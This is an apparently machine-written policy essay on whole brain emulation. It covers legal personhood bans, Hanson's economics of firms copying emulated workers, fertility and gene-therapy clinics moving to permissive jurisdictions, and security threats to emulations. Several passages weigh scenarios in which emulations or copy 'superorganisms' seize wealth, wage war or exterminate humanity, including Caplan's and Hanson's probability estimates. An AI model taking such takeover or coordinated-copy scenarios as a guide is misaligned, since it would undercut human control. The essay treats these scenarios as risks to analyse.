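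The responsibility argument also assumes that somebody designed the machine's behaviour or can control it. But an emulation's habits come from the donor, who is dead. Ohio's bill could make a developer liable for a defect in design, but it's unclear whether a donor's bad temper would count as one. An owner who must pay for any harm an emulation causes also has a strong incentive to restrain it or edit its personality. The bans don't protect emulations from mistreatment either, because an operator who mistreats one has not wronged anyone the law recognises.

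Some sponsors had other reasons. Those in Idaho and Utah mainly wanted to stop environmentalists and animal-rights groups from winning rights for rivers and cows, which has little to do with emulation. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Pody, who wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". When asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. This kind of religious argument could count against emulations if the soul leaves at death and no scan can capture it, but it cannot help a court determine whether a particular program is in pain.

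The Regulatory Review criticises the bans because none of them expires or provides for a scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either would suit emulation, which is probably decades away. A legislature could also add a sentence saying that its ban does not decide the status of a program copied from a particular human brain. That would keep makers responsible for ordinary AI and leave courts free to hear a claim brought by an emulation.

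## Robin Hanson's scenario: how a firm could pay for and use the first emulations

Where an emulation counts as property by default, a company could pay to make one and keep whatever the emulation earned. Since the early 1990s, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been working out how such a business might run. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he argued that investors would fund emulations as soon as emulations could do ordinary jobs. He later expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Both assume light regulation, which he calls a baseline for analysis and not a recommendation. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes him as expecting the book to be useful in at least 30% of possible futures if his main assumptions hold.

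### Why wages would fall

The scenario requires computers that are fast and cheap, scanners that can record a whole brain in detail, and models of how each type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs. Once all three exist, an emulation is a file that can be copied, so a firm that wants another trained worker pays only for the computer to run the copy.

In Hanson's example, an emulated contract lawyer gets offers to have herself copied. Each copy would start life owing money for its hardware, and she agrees as long as the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse such offers, copies of the few who accept keep entering the market until the pay for contract law falls to the lowest amount that any of them will take, and human lawyers have to compete at that price. In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four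 times the cost of hardware once firms have scanned 1,000 people.

Total output would rise at the same time. Factories today can make machines quickly, but nobody can make workers quickly, so each extra machine adds less than the last. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson attributes faster growth mainly to escaping this limit. In a standard textbook model, output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

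Growth would then depend on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. Hanson cites 3D printers that can print half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He settles on an economy that doubles every month, compared with about every 15 years now.

This would greatly benefit people who own shares or land, but not those who live on wages. Hanson therefore wants governments to tax emulations and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He argues that a ban would only move the work to another country, and that the delay would make the eventual change more sudden because computers would be cheaper by then. He also opposes segregating emulations or treating them as property, arguing that groups with close ties to the rest of society seldom revolt. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law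 professor Peter Salib similarly argues that giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the risk of them attacking people.

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes replied that most people have little reason to expect a share of the gains, and he called for redistribution and limits on copying. Hanson asked who would count as poor, since a tax on each copy would take money from workers on subsistence pay and give it to much richer humans. He also doubted that any government could keep emulations' wages above ten times the unregulated level. These are fair objections, but Hughes has the stronger case on the main point, because Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain depends on people owning assets they don't have or on transfers that no legislature has passed.

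### Whom firms would scan first, and where

How much warning people get, and how many can take part, depends on which technology arrives last. If it is cheap computers, Hanson expects people to see the change coming and many to be able to join in. If it is scanning, people still see the change coming, but few can take part. If it is the cell models, a few firms could start with little warning. This third case looks quite plausible, since biologists still know so little about how connections change as a brain learns. It would also suit a company that already had frozen brains in storage.

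Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), he said that profit-seeking firms would look for the smartest and most conscientious workers. Copies of the first few dozen people scanned could end up filling nearly every kind of job, because they would have more experience and a better track record than copies of any newcomer.

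This is hard to reconcile with the law on death, since a healthy engineer of 45 doesn't qualify for an assisted death in Oregon. A footnote in the 1994 essay suggests that many early emulations might instead come from cryonics patients, if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. Hanson advised such patients to give that permission explicitly. But most people die old, and few have had their brains fixed in time. The best candidate a firm could lawfully find might be a skilled, middle-aged person dying of a disease that has left their thinking mostly intact.

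Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports Hanson's guess that the first city of emulations could be in Norway, because dense computing needs cold water. He expects most emulations to end up in a few cities. Two that run at 1,000 times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay, so a new emulation is most valuable where the others already are. Rivals would therefore struggle to catch up with the first city. If output doubled every month, a city that started six months early would have 64 times its rival's output (2⁶ = 64).

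Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change could happen within five years once it began. He advised places to be ready to loosen their rules quickly so that the development happens nearby.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, finds the speed absurd. His long review for Econlib, an economics website, accepts that the emulation economy would start in whichever country has the most favourable rules, but points out that even those countries have plenty of regulation. Zoning alone could slow it down. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city with a chance to dominate the world would find ways around its own obstacles. History is evidence that such obstacles eventually fall,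 but not that they fall within months. The business could still be profitable if the economy grew far more slowly than doubling every month.

### How many copies would repay $10 billion?

Suppose, for illustration, that the first emulation costs $10 billion, and that each copy earns $100,000 a year and costs $40,000 a year in hardware. Each copy then produces a surplus of $60,000 a year, so the firm recovers its money after about 167,000 copy-years (10,000,000,000 ÷ 60,000), for example with 16,700 copies working for ten years. If the first emulation instead cost $100 billion, the figure Schons extrapolated for the first human connectome, the firm would need ten times as many copy-years.

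Interest can make small projects unworkable. With 10,000 copies, the firm would have a surplus of $600 million a year and need nearly 17 years to repay an interest-free loan. At 5% interest, repayment would take 37 years. At 6%, interest would take the entire surplus, so the firm could never repay the principal. With 100,000 copies, it could repay a 5% loan in under two years.

| What changes | Surplus per copy-year | Copy-years needed |
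|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the firm keeps everything | $60,000 | 167,000 |
| The government taxes each copy $20,000 a year | $40,000 | 250,000 |
| The firm pays each copy $30,000 a year | $30,000 | 333,000 |
| Each copy keeps 30% of its computing time for itself, as Hughes proposed | $30,000 | 333,000 |
| A tenth of the copies quit each year, and the firm must run each of them for ten more years | $20,000 | 500,000 |
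| Competition cuts earnings to $50,000 | $10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Competition cuts earnings to $40,000 | $0 | Never |

The tax row supports Hanson's preference for taxing over banning, because the government would have collected $5 billion by the time the investors recovered their $10 billion.

Competition threatens the firm more than wages do. Giving the emulations half the surplus only doubles the number of copy-years needed to recover the investment. But if a rival's copies push earnings down to the cost of hardware, as Hanson theorizes they eventually might, the investors never recover their money. The first firm therefore has to earn it back before rivals arrive, or limit the number of copies to keep prices up. Hanson compares this to software, which companies sell for far more than the cost of another copy to recover their development costs.

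Emulations could also own their earnings and repay the investors' money as a loan. If 167,000 copies shared the $10 billion equally, each would owe $60,000. Repaying that over ten years at 5% interest would take about $7,800 a year, and each copy would keep some $52,000 after paying for its hardware. So a business could survive even if its workers had full legal rights, provided that courts made each copy repay a debt its original had agreed to. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse credit to every copy of a person if one deliberately defaulted, or could lend to all the copies jointly.

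Letting copies quit would probably cost the firm little if it can start a fresh copy whenever one leaves. If it may not replace them, and a tenth of the remaining copies quit each year, an initial 10,000 will supply only 100,000 copy-years in total, and the project fails. Supporting those who quit could also be much cheaper than in the table, because Hanson expects retired emulations to run slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, the hardware would cost $40 a year. The greater danger is that copies of one person may all quit in the same week for the same reason, a risk that an ordinary employer of 10,000 different people seldom faces.

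A limit on copying would do the most to stop a firm recovering its investment. A single emulation at human speed would need 167,000 years to repay $10 billion. Running it faster doesn't solve the problem, because the hardware cost rises with the speed and Hanson expects a working mind to become too inflexible after perhaps a century of experience. One emulation would therefore produce a surplus of about $6 million over its career. Any investor would want the donor to consent to thousands of copies before the scan, and would want assurance that the emulation could not withdraw that consent afterwards, which nobody can give if the emulation is legally a person.

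### Five ways to own an emulation

| Arrangement | Who bears the financial risk | The law it depends on | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns everything | Shareholders | Forced-labour law must not protect emulations | Making many copies quickly |
| The donor holds shares | Shareholders, including the donor's estate | Securities law, and trust law if the emulation cannot own shares | Choosing donors whose copies will cooperate |
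| A nonprofit is the custodian | Philanthropists and lenders | Charity law, and clear ownership of the scan | Following the donor's instructions |
| A state runs the programme | Taxpayers | Public law, and forced-labour treaties | National advantage |
| An open consortium shares the work | Its members | Data ownership and licensing | Wide use of the result |

A company that owns everything has the strongest reason to invest, but it would also lose the most if the law changed. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work extracted from "any person" under threat of a penalty, so a firm in a state that denies emulations personhood might be safe for now. But if a court later ruled that emulations were persons, the firm's assets would become people with claims against it. Investors who saw a 30% chance of losing everything this way before they were repaid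 would want at least $14.3 billion if it didn't happen ($10 billion ÷ 0.7), or about 238,000 copy-years.

Shares would give the donor some of the gain. American law generally treats an investment as a security if the profits come from other people's efforts, so the firm would have to register the offer or qualify for an exemption, and tell donors about the risks. The donor would be dead before the shares paid anything. If the emulation couldn't own them, they would have to go into a trust like Ruth's. Shares that become valuable only after the donor's death also give relatives a reason to encourage it.

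A nonprofit has less reason to exploit the emulation, but may never raise enough money. Nectome's planned storage fund, for instance, would fall far short. A nonprofit could borrow, but lenders would press for more copies just as shareholders would. Its trustees might also keep postponing the scan, because nobody can blame them while the brain is safely frozen.

A government could afford $10 billion and could itself write the law on emulations' status, but it would also be judging its own conduct. The forced-labour convention exempts compulsory military service, so a state could recognise emulations as people and still conscript them.

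Publishing brain maps openly works well, but publishing an emulated person could be disastrous. Hanson imagines "open source" emulations who let anyone copy them for almost any job. Other workers could then charge only for how much better they were than the free emulations. A consortium that published one competent emulation would push wages down at once and might ruin every company still paying off its scans. If the emulation objected to how strangers were using it, nobody could recall the files.

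The best arrangement probably combines grants with commercial work. Charities and governments, which already fund most brain mapping, could pay for the first human scan. A trust could then own the scan and let companies employ the emulation on terms it accepts. Nobody would need to make 10,000 copies of the emulation to repay a $10 billion debt.

### Copies that act as one group

A firm with one donor would have a workforce of copies of the same person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. These groups would have an advantage because an employer could save the emulation when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that point for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times. If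 it tripled earnings to $300,000 per copy-year, the firm in the example would recover its money after about 38,000 copy-years instead of 167,000. At one copy per hour-long task and 2,000 working hours a year, it would delete about 77 million copies in that time.

Such a group could try thousands of training methods on itself and keep only the best result. It could also limit its own numbers to keep its price high, without patents or courts. Shulman expects countries that allow these groups to outgrow those that forbid them, until the others drop their rules or lose their influence. He adds that a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might see losing 90% of them in a war as routine, whereas a population of individuals would never start such a war. But copies with stable, tested loyalties could also inspect each other's countries and make arms treaties easier to enforce.

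In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that contracts, property rights and trade would achieve most of these gains without shared values. Emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that its life will end when it can no longer cover its costs. Constantly reverting to a single saved version would also lose what the copies had learned in different jobs. He accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

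Hanson's reply is convincing about efficiency but less so about power. Contracts need an independent court to enforce them, and Shulman's concern includes groups large enough to staff the police. A group also doesn't have to span the world to have this kind of power. If all 16,700 workers at a firm are copies of one person, they can strike without a union, and a small country whose economy depended on them would have little choice but to negotiate.

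### Caplan on humans and slavery

Caplan complains that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but writes as though emulations were as human as anyone else. In a shorter assessment for Econlib (2016), he says a neutral author would have given biological humans about half the book, whereas Hanson gave them about 2%. Hanson answers that very little happens to biological humans during the year or two he describes, so equal coverage would have made for a very short book. That explains the imbalance, but biological humans would have to vote on whether to allow what he describes.

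A fast emulation can experience a thousand or more years in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over a calendar year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" that emulations would leave humans alone, as workers today leave pensioners alone. After a public debate, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson wrote that he had meant "at most" 30%. Even as an upper limit, that figure is hard to reconcile with advice to loosen regulation quickly.

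Caplan also predicts that most people, and therefore most courts, would not see emulations as human. He expects owners to copy the most docile workers they can find and threaten the copies with pain or deletion. Hanson replies that threats work mainly for routine physical labour, and that torture would not get the best work from the world's most productive people. He adds that slavery has been uncommon in history. However, Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some statements in Hanson's summary of the research "simply wrong".

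Hanson's best argument is that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since a worker who earns only the cost of its hardware leaves nothing for an owner to take. But low wages protect later emulations better than the first ones. Ownership is very profitable while earnings are still $60,000 above the hardware cost, which is also when investors are trying to recover $10 billion.

He also argues, in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans destroy the brain, either the donors expect good treatment or someone kills them against their will. This overlooks people who are already dead, whom his 1994 footnote proposed as donors. For example, someone who dies in 2027 hoping for revival cannot bargain with a company that buys their brain in 2077.

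### If AI does the work first

In both works, Hanson assumes that ordinary AI remains far behind human ability. In the book, he supposes that it will be less than halfway there when the first emulations arrive. In a talk about the book, also called *The Age of Em*, he put human-level AI two to four centuries away. AI has advanced far faster, and it now does a good deal of the office work he expected emulations to do. The typical emulated worker in the 1994 essay is a contract lawyer, yet Hanson says in a footnote that the computers of the day might already have been fast enough to run "an A.I. contract lawyer".

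For the firm in the example, cheap AI has the same effect as a cheap rival. If an AI system drafts contracts equally well for $5,000 a year, no client will pay $100,000 for an emulation. If the firm matches the AI's price, each copy loses $35,000 a year, because its hardware costs $40,000. AI could also make the first emulation much cheaper by tracing cells and fitting models automatically, but the firm can't recover even that lower cost if every copy runs at a loss.

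Hanson can reply that he made the 1994 argument conditional on uploads coming first, and that the book includes faster AI progress among its variations. He also expected the emulation economy to double many times before anyone built human-level AI, but that reply now looks weak because no laboratory has emulated even a mouse brain.

Some demand would remain from researchers who want emulations to study, and some customers might pay extra for a particular person's judgement or company. The most reliable buyers would be donors who want to survive. They would be paying for an emulation rather than investing in one, so it would not have to earn anything. A donor rich enough to cover the whole cost would have no financial reason to allow a second copy.

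## Medical procedures that moved to permissive places: Mexico, Britain, Próspera and Montana

Hanson expects the first emulation firms to set up wherever the rules are loosest. Fertility doctors and gene-therapy companies have already done this with living patients. Their experience shows what a firm gains by moving abroad and how easily it can lose the legal permission it moved to get.

### One treatment split between New York and Guadalajara

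Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits only from its mother. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. A Jordanian couple had lost two children to one such disease, one at eight months and the other at six years, when they went to John Zhang, a fertility doctor with a clinic in New York and branches in Mexico. Zhang offered them mitochondrial replacement. His team took the chromosomes out of a donor's egg, put in the chromosomes from the mother's egg, and fertilised the result with the father's sperm. The donor's healthy mitochondria stayed in the egg.

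No American statute specifically forbids this. But in December 2015 Congress used a budget bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money on applications for research that gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change. A clinic may not use an unlicensed biological product on patients without such an application, so the spending restriction is in effect a ban.

Zhang's team altered five eggs in New York and got one embryo with the normal number of chromosomes. They froze it and shipped it to Guadalajara, where colleagues transferred it to the mother. She returned to New York and gave birth on 6 April 2016. Zhang's written request for an FDA meeting about a clinical trial is dated 22 April, 16 days later.

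When the news broke that September, Zhang reportedly said he had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules". Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, disagreed. A federal regulation allows research on assisted fertilisation only to overcome sterility that nothing else can solve, and this patient could conceive. They estimated the largest possible fine at about $62,000. In a later note, they explained that they had written the paper before Zhang's team disclosed that it had altered the eggs in New York. According to Johnson and Bowman (2022), in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano eventually concluded that Mexican law could not be applied to the team's conduct. Gizmodo called the arrangement a "tricky legal work-around", since each country's rules obstructed a different half of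 the treatment.

American law did apply to the part of the procedure done in New York. In August 2017 the FDA (2017) told Zhang in a letter that the embryo was legally both a drug and a biological product, and that its export had not qualified for any of the available exemptions. It also complained that he was still advertising the technique, including for age-related infertility, after promising not to use it again in the United States without permission. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green disputed a critic's claim that the team had clearly intended to breach FDA rules. The letter came 16 months after the birth and imposed no penalty. Johnson and Bowman found that the FDA took no further action.

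### Britain was about seven years slower

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, after more than a decade of research and debate, according to Scientific American. Parliament allowed the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license clinics. The regulator has licensed only one, in Newcastle, and must also approve each patient. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results.

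| | New York and Guadalajara | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | April 2016 | By 2023 |
| Who approved it | An ethics board in Mexico, but none in the United States | Parliament, then the regulator for the clinic and for each patient |
| Scale | One couple, one birth | 22 women treated, eight births |
| Follow-up | Planned to age 18, but published only to seven months | An 18-month study, with checks offered to age five |
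| Public record | A conference abstract, then a journal article | The regulator publishes its decisions, and the clinic published detailed results in 2025 |
| Public consent | None sought | A vote in both houses of Parliament |

Zhang's route was much faster, and it seems to have worked for this family. But other doctors learned little from it, because the parents declined further tests of their son's mitochondrial DNA unless they would benefit him. The British records are more useful. Newcastle Hospitals found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the eight babies and levels of at most 20% in the other three, well below the 80% at which these mutations cause disease. One child had an abnormal heart rhythm. The doctors doubt that the technique caused it, but they need records of many children to be sure.

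Britain was not especially open, though. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* notes that the public first heard of the births from a newspaper in 2023. The approval process also did nothing for families who needed help in 2016. The regulator, the HFEA, reports that it had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, a small number for ten years of legal treatment.

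The British model suits the later steps, scanning and running the emulation, much better than it suits the donor's death, because a fixed brain can wait seven years for a legislature, unlike a dying donor. A regulator could approve one scan at a time, require the laboratory to publish its failures, and inspect the emulation afterwards. Parliament would first have to create these powers, and a later Parliament could remove them. But investors would probably consider a statute passed after long public debate much safer than an unnoticed gap in the law.

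Zhang's work shows the risk of relying on a gap in the law. Mexico's Congress was already considering restrictive amendments to the country's health law, and Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano report that conservative politicians used his case to argue for passing them quickly. One proposal would have banned taking sperm, eggs or embryos out of the country. A firm that scanned a human brain in a country with no law on the subject could provoke a similar reaction, and the country might then ban the procedure.

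### How doctors and firms chose the next country

Zhang and colleagues in China had already reported a pregnancy from a related technique in 2003. None of the three fetuses survived, and the health ministry promptly prohibited using the method to treat infertility. After the FDA blocked him in the United States, Zhang joined a clinic in Kyiv, where the second known birth from mitochondrial replacement had taken place in January 2017. Their joint company charged Ukrainians about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. A professional society gave the first approval in Kyiv, and Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences provided an ethics review almost two years after the first birth.

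Embryotools, a Spanish firm, made a more cautious choice. Spanish law requires a favourable report from a national commission before anyone tries a new fertility technique, so the firm ran its trial in Greece and suggested it would seek Spanish approval if the results were good. Greece inspects fertility clinics through a regulator and punishes reproductive cloning, but the regulator could approve the trial under powers it already had. A firm that wants to publish its results and later sell at home has good reason to prefer a country with a cooperative regulator to one with none. An emulation company would probably make the same choice.

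The technique has since spread to patients with much less to gain. A 2026 investigation by *Nature*, summarised by Liu Xia, found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering it to women with no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv sells packages from $7,400. In a 2019 study of 30 infertility patients, only one gave birth. The Greek trial had six births among 25 participants but no control group, and Progress Educational Trust reports that the trial's lead author cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Some specialists fear that many more children have been born through the technique without long-term monitoring.

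The law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (2026) that the American barriers harm infertile patients, and that the technique can help women with poor-quality eggs and repeated IVF failures. She may be right for some patients, but the clinics selling it abroad are not collecting the evidence that would show which ones.

Emulation could follow the same course. A country might let a laboratory scan a few terminally ill volunteers who had recorded detailed consent. Once the laboratory existed, its owners would want more brains, and the easiest to obtain might be those of people who had signed cryonics contracts decades earlier and never mentioned scanning.

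### Próspera: choosing your own rules

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., developed it under a 2013 law that let investors set up zones with their own taxes, courts and regulations. Próspera advertises American common law for civil and commercial dealings and claims more than $120 million in American investment.

A firm in a regulated industry in Próspera can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list, write its own rules and ask the zone to accept them, or operate under common-law liability with insurance to cover the people it harms. Minicircle, a startup from Texas, went there to offer a gene therapy that the FDA has not approved. Its staff inject small rings of DNA that make the customer's cells produce follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The treatment has cost about $25,000, and no large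 controlled trial has shown that it works. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports that the zone also has an agreement with a subsidiary of Merck KGaA, a much bigger German company, to promote biotechnology projects.

This flexibility does not extend to killing. The 2013 law is usually read as leaving Honduran criminal law in force inside the zones, and Honduras has no assisted-dying law. A preservation team would therefore risk the same charges there as Donaldson's helpers did in California, so the brain would have to arrive already fixed.

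Próspera could be useful both before and after a donor's death. Minicircle's product makes living cells produce unfamiliar proteins, and E11 Bio's barcodes would require cells in a human donor to do the same, although reaching neurons throughout the brain is far harder than an injection under the skin. A firm could propose its own rules for trying the barcodes on a volunteer, who would then have to go elsewhere to die. After the death, Próspera could license a laboratory to scan the brain or a computer centre to run the emulation. It might also let an emulation sign contracts under its civil rules, but courts elsewhere would not have to recognise them.

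### Fifty years of legal stability

According to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025), the state guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years. Events since then have been less stable:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Honduran Supreme Court upholds the zones |
| 2022 | A new left-wing government revokes the law behind them |
| 2023 | Congress ends its session without the second vote needed to remove the zones from the constitution |
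| 2024 | The Supreme Court declares the zones unconstitutional, and Honduras leaves the World Bank's investment court |
| March 2026 | A new conservative president signs the investment court's convention again |
| July 2026 | The economy ministry signs an agreement with Próspera |
| September 2026 | The state's chief lawyer files a criminal complaint against people who run the zone |

The guarantee lasted nine years. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, describes the zones as a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 elections. The next presidential election is due in 2029, so a company that started building a laboratory now might have to deal with a different government before it scanned its first brain.

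The company's main protection is its claim against Honduras, which IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts at $10.8 billion, about 90 times the investment the zone advertises. The Intercept (2024) presents the case as investors using the World Bank to impose policies that Honduran voters had rejected. The company can reply that it relied on a written promise when it invested, and in Próspera (2023) it argued that the missing second vote left room for a settlement. In January 2026, Honduras asked the tribunal to decide some objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction first, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) ruled on that request in March. No final award appears to have followed.

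The government has since moved closer to the investors. ICSID (2026) quotes the World Bank's president calling the signature a sign that Honduras is "open for business", and LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) reports that ratification had followed by July. In a critical editorial, *Próspera*, Pineda (2026) says that the July agreement recognises the zone as a representative to foreign investors, and asks how the president can legitimise something the Supreme Court has found unconstitutional. The agreement was made with one minister and does not overturn the court's ruling.

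The September dispute began when the zone appointed its own civil prosecutor (Lopez, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, 2026). The state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, then asked prosecutors to act against the zone's executives for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). The zone proposed talks the next day (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The people who issue the zone's permits could therefore be prosecuted for doing so, even with a sympathetic president in office.

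Próspera warns that its legal stability is not guaranteed and that anyone who relies on it knowingly accepts the risk. If the zone closed, an investment tribunal could award shareholders compensation, but it would not reopen a laboratory. Brain donors and emulations would have no claim because they are not shareholders.

### Montana: a state licence under federal drug law

In 2025 Montana created a licence for "experimental treatment centers". These centres may offer drugs, biological products and devices that have passed a phase 1 trial, the first small test of safety in people, but lack FDA approval. Patients must give informed consent but need not be terminally ill, a requirement Montana dropped in 2023. Each centre must spend 2% of its net profits helping Montana residents get access to experimental treatments.

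The licence protects a clinic from state penalties, but Montana cannot waive the federal rule on unlicensed biological products that Zhang faced. A 2018 federal "right to try" law makes an exception for people with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments. Healthy customers do not qualify, so a manufacturer who supplied the drug to them would rely on the FDA not enforcing the rule. Licensed cannabis shops have relied on similar federal inaction for years, but a company with one expensive product and a few identifiable customers would be an easier target.

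The Montana law matters for emulation only while the donor is alive. A centre might implant electrodes to record the donor's brain activity, or give a treatment that labels neurons for a later scan. The electrodes or the label would first have to go through a phase 1 trial. Próspera might host that trial, although Montana's officials might not accept the results.

Preserving a dead person's brain is not a treatment, so the licence would neither authorise nor prevent it. But Montana has an unusual advantage, because its Supreme Court held in 2009 that a terminally ill patient's consent can protect a doctor who prescribes a lethal drug. A donor could therefore spend months being recorded at a licensed centre and then die in the same state, with a preservation team waiting. Montana's legislature could stop either the recording or the assisted death with an ordinary statute, and the FDA could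 stop the recording without consulting the state.

### Why emulation is harder to host than a fertility treatment

Zhang needed two countries within a few months because his patient was waiting. An emulation firm could spread the death, the scan and the running program over three countries and several decades, and look for the best host for each step.

American drug law would also restrict the shipment less. The FDA could object to Zhang's export because it regarded the embryo as a drug. A fixed brain leaving Oregon would normally count as human remains, but the FDA would have a reason to get involved if a company advertised preservation as a treatment.

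Cost makes the small, permissive places less attractive. Zhang's clinics already had most of the equipment they needed, and he told Gizmodo that a treatment could cost up to $100,000. The forum analysis's lower estimate for imaging one human brain is $4 billion, about 33 times all the American investment Próspera advertises. Investors who put that much into microscopes would want a government that is unlikely to seize the microscopes. That favours a large, stable country with a licensing system over a zone that has lost in its country's Supreme Court.

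A change of government would also threaten the scan more than the finished emulation. If officials stopped a scan halfway, part of the brain would already be gone, and they could hold the remaining sections as evidence or order their burial. A finished emulation, at ten bytes for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, would take up one petabyte. That would fit on a few dozen large disks, so the operator could send a copy abroad before the police arrived. A firm therefore needs its most secure permission for the scan, which might last a year or more, and could accept a less secure one for running the emulation.

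The emulation itself might disagree, because a copy sent to Tennessee would be property there. By contrast, the son Zhang's patient brought home has the same rights as any other child, regardless of how the FDA viewed the embryo.

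## What governments could do about a permissive jurisdiction

A government that objects to emulation in another country might be worried about its own security, the donor or the emulation. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concentrated on security, asking whether the technology could be catastrophic and what policy could do about it. Their answers depend heavily on how hard computers are to break into.

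### Conflict, theft and openness

Eckersley listed the main dangers in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A ruthless person could gain great power as an emulation. A billionaire who leads badly today will probably build a bad organisation, but an emulation's copies would all want the same thing, so a thousand times the money could buy a thousand times the capacity. Groups of emulations that feared each other would have reason to attack first. Competition could also favour the emulations that copied themselves most, and they might end up owning everything without violence.

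Insecure computers would make this worse. Malware could erase an emulation and leave its hardware for the attacker to use, so killing an emulation might be easier than killing a person with a body. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but they expected it to destabilise international politics if computing time were easy to steal.

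Their conclusion about secrecy also depends on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. Open development is safer if they can, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They leaned towards the first view and tentatively recommended open science and free software.

In 2026 nobody can promise that level of security. Criminals routinely break into cloud accounts and use the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating a half-second delay discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a free program found on most Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. The project's openness let the attacker in and also let an outsider catch the attack, which supports both halves of Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusion. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense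 Methods* (2026), a review of security for devices that connect to the brain, warns that one attack can enable another. For example, a tampered component can open a hidden channel, and a stolen password can help an attacker forge the proof that a device is genuine.

An emulation would be most vulnerable to its own operator. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* raises the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not act in your interests. Some processors now encrypt their memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. But in 2025 academics extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors of this kind with equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an operator always has.

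An early emulation's best protection against theft might be its size. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the forum analysis, puts the data at roughly 2 petabytes, which would take 18 days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Running it would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which are high-end AI chips, so only a state or a large company could use a stolen copy. This protection would not last. If the capacity of a chip doubled every two years, 20 new chips could do the work of 20,000 old ones after 20 years, and a thief could keep the copy until then.

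Laboratories could safely publish test results and most of their scanning methods, but they should keep every human scan private, because a leak cannot be undone.

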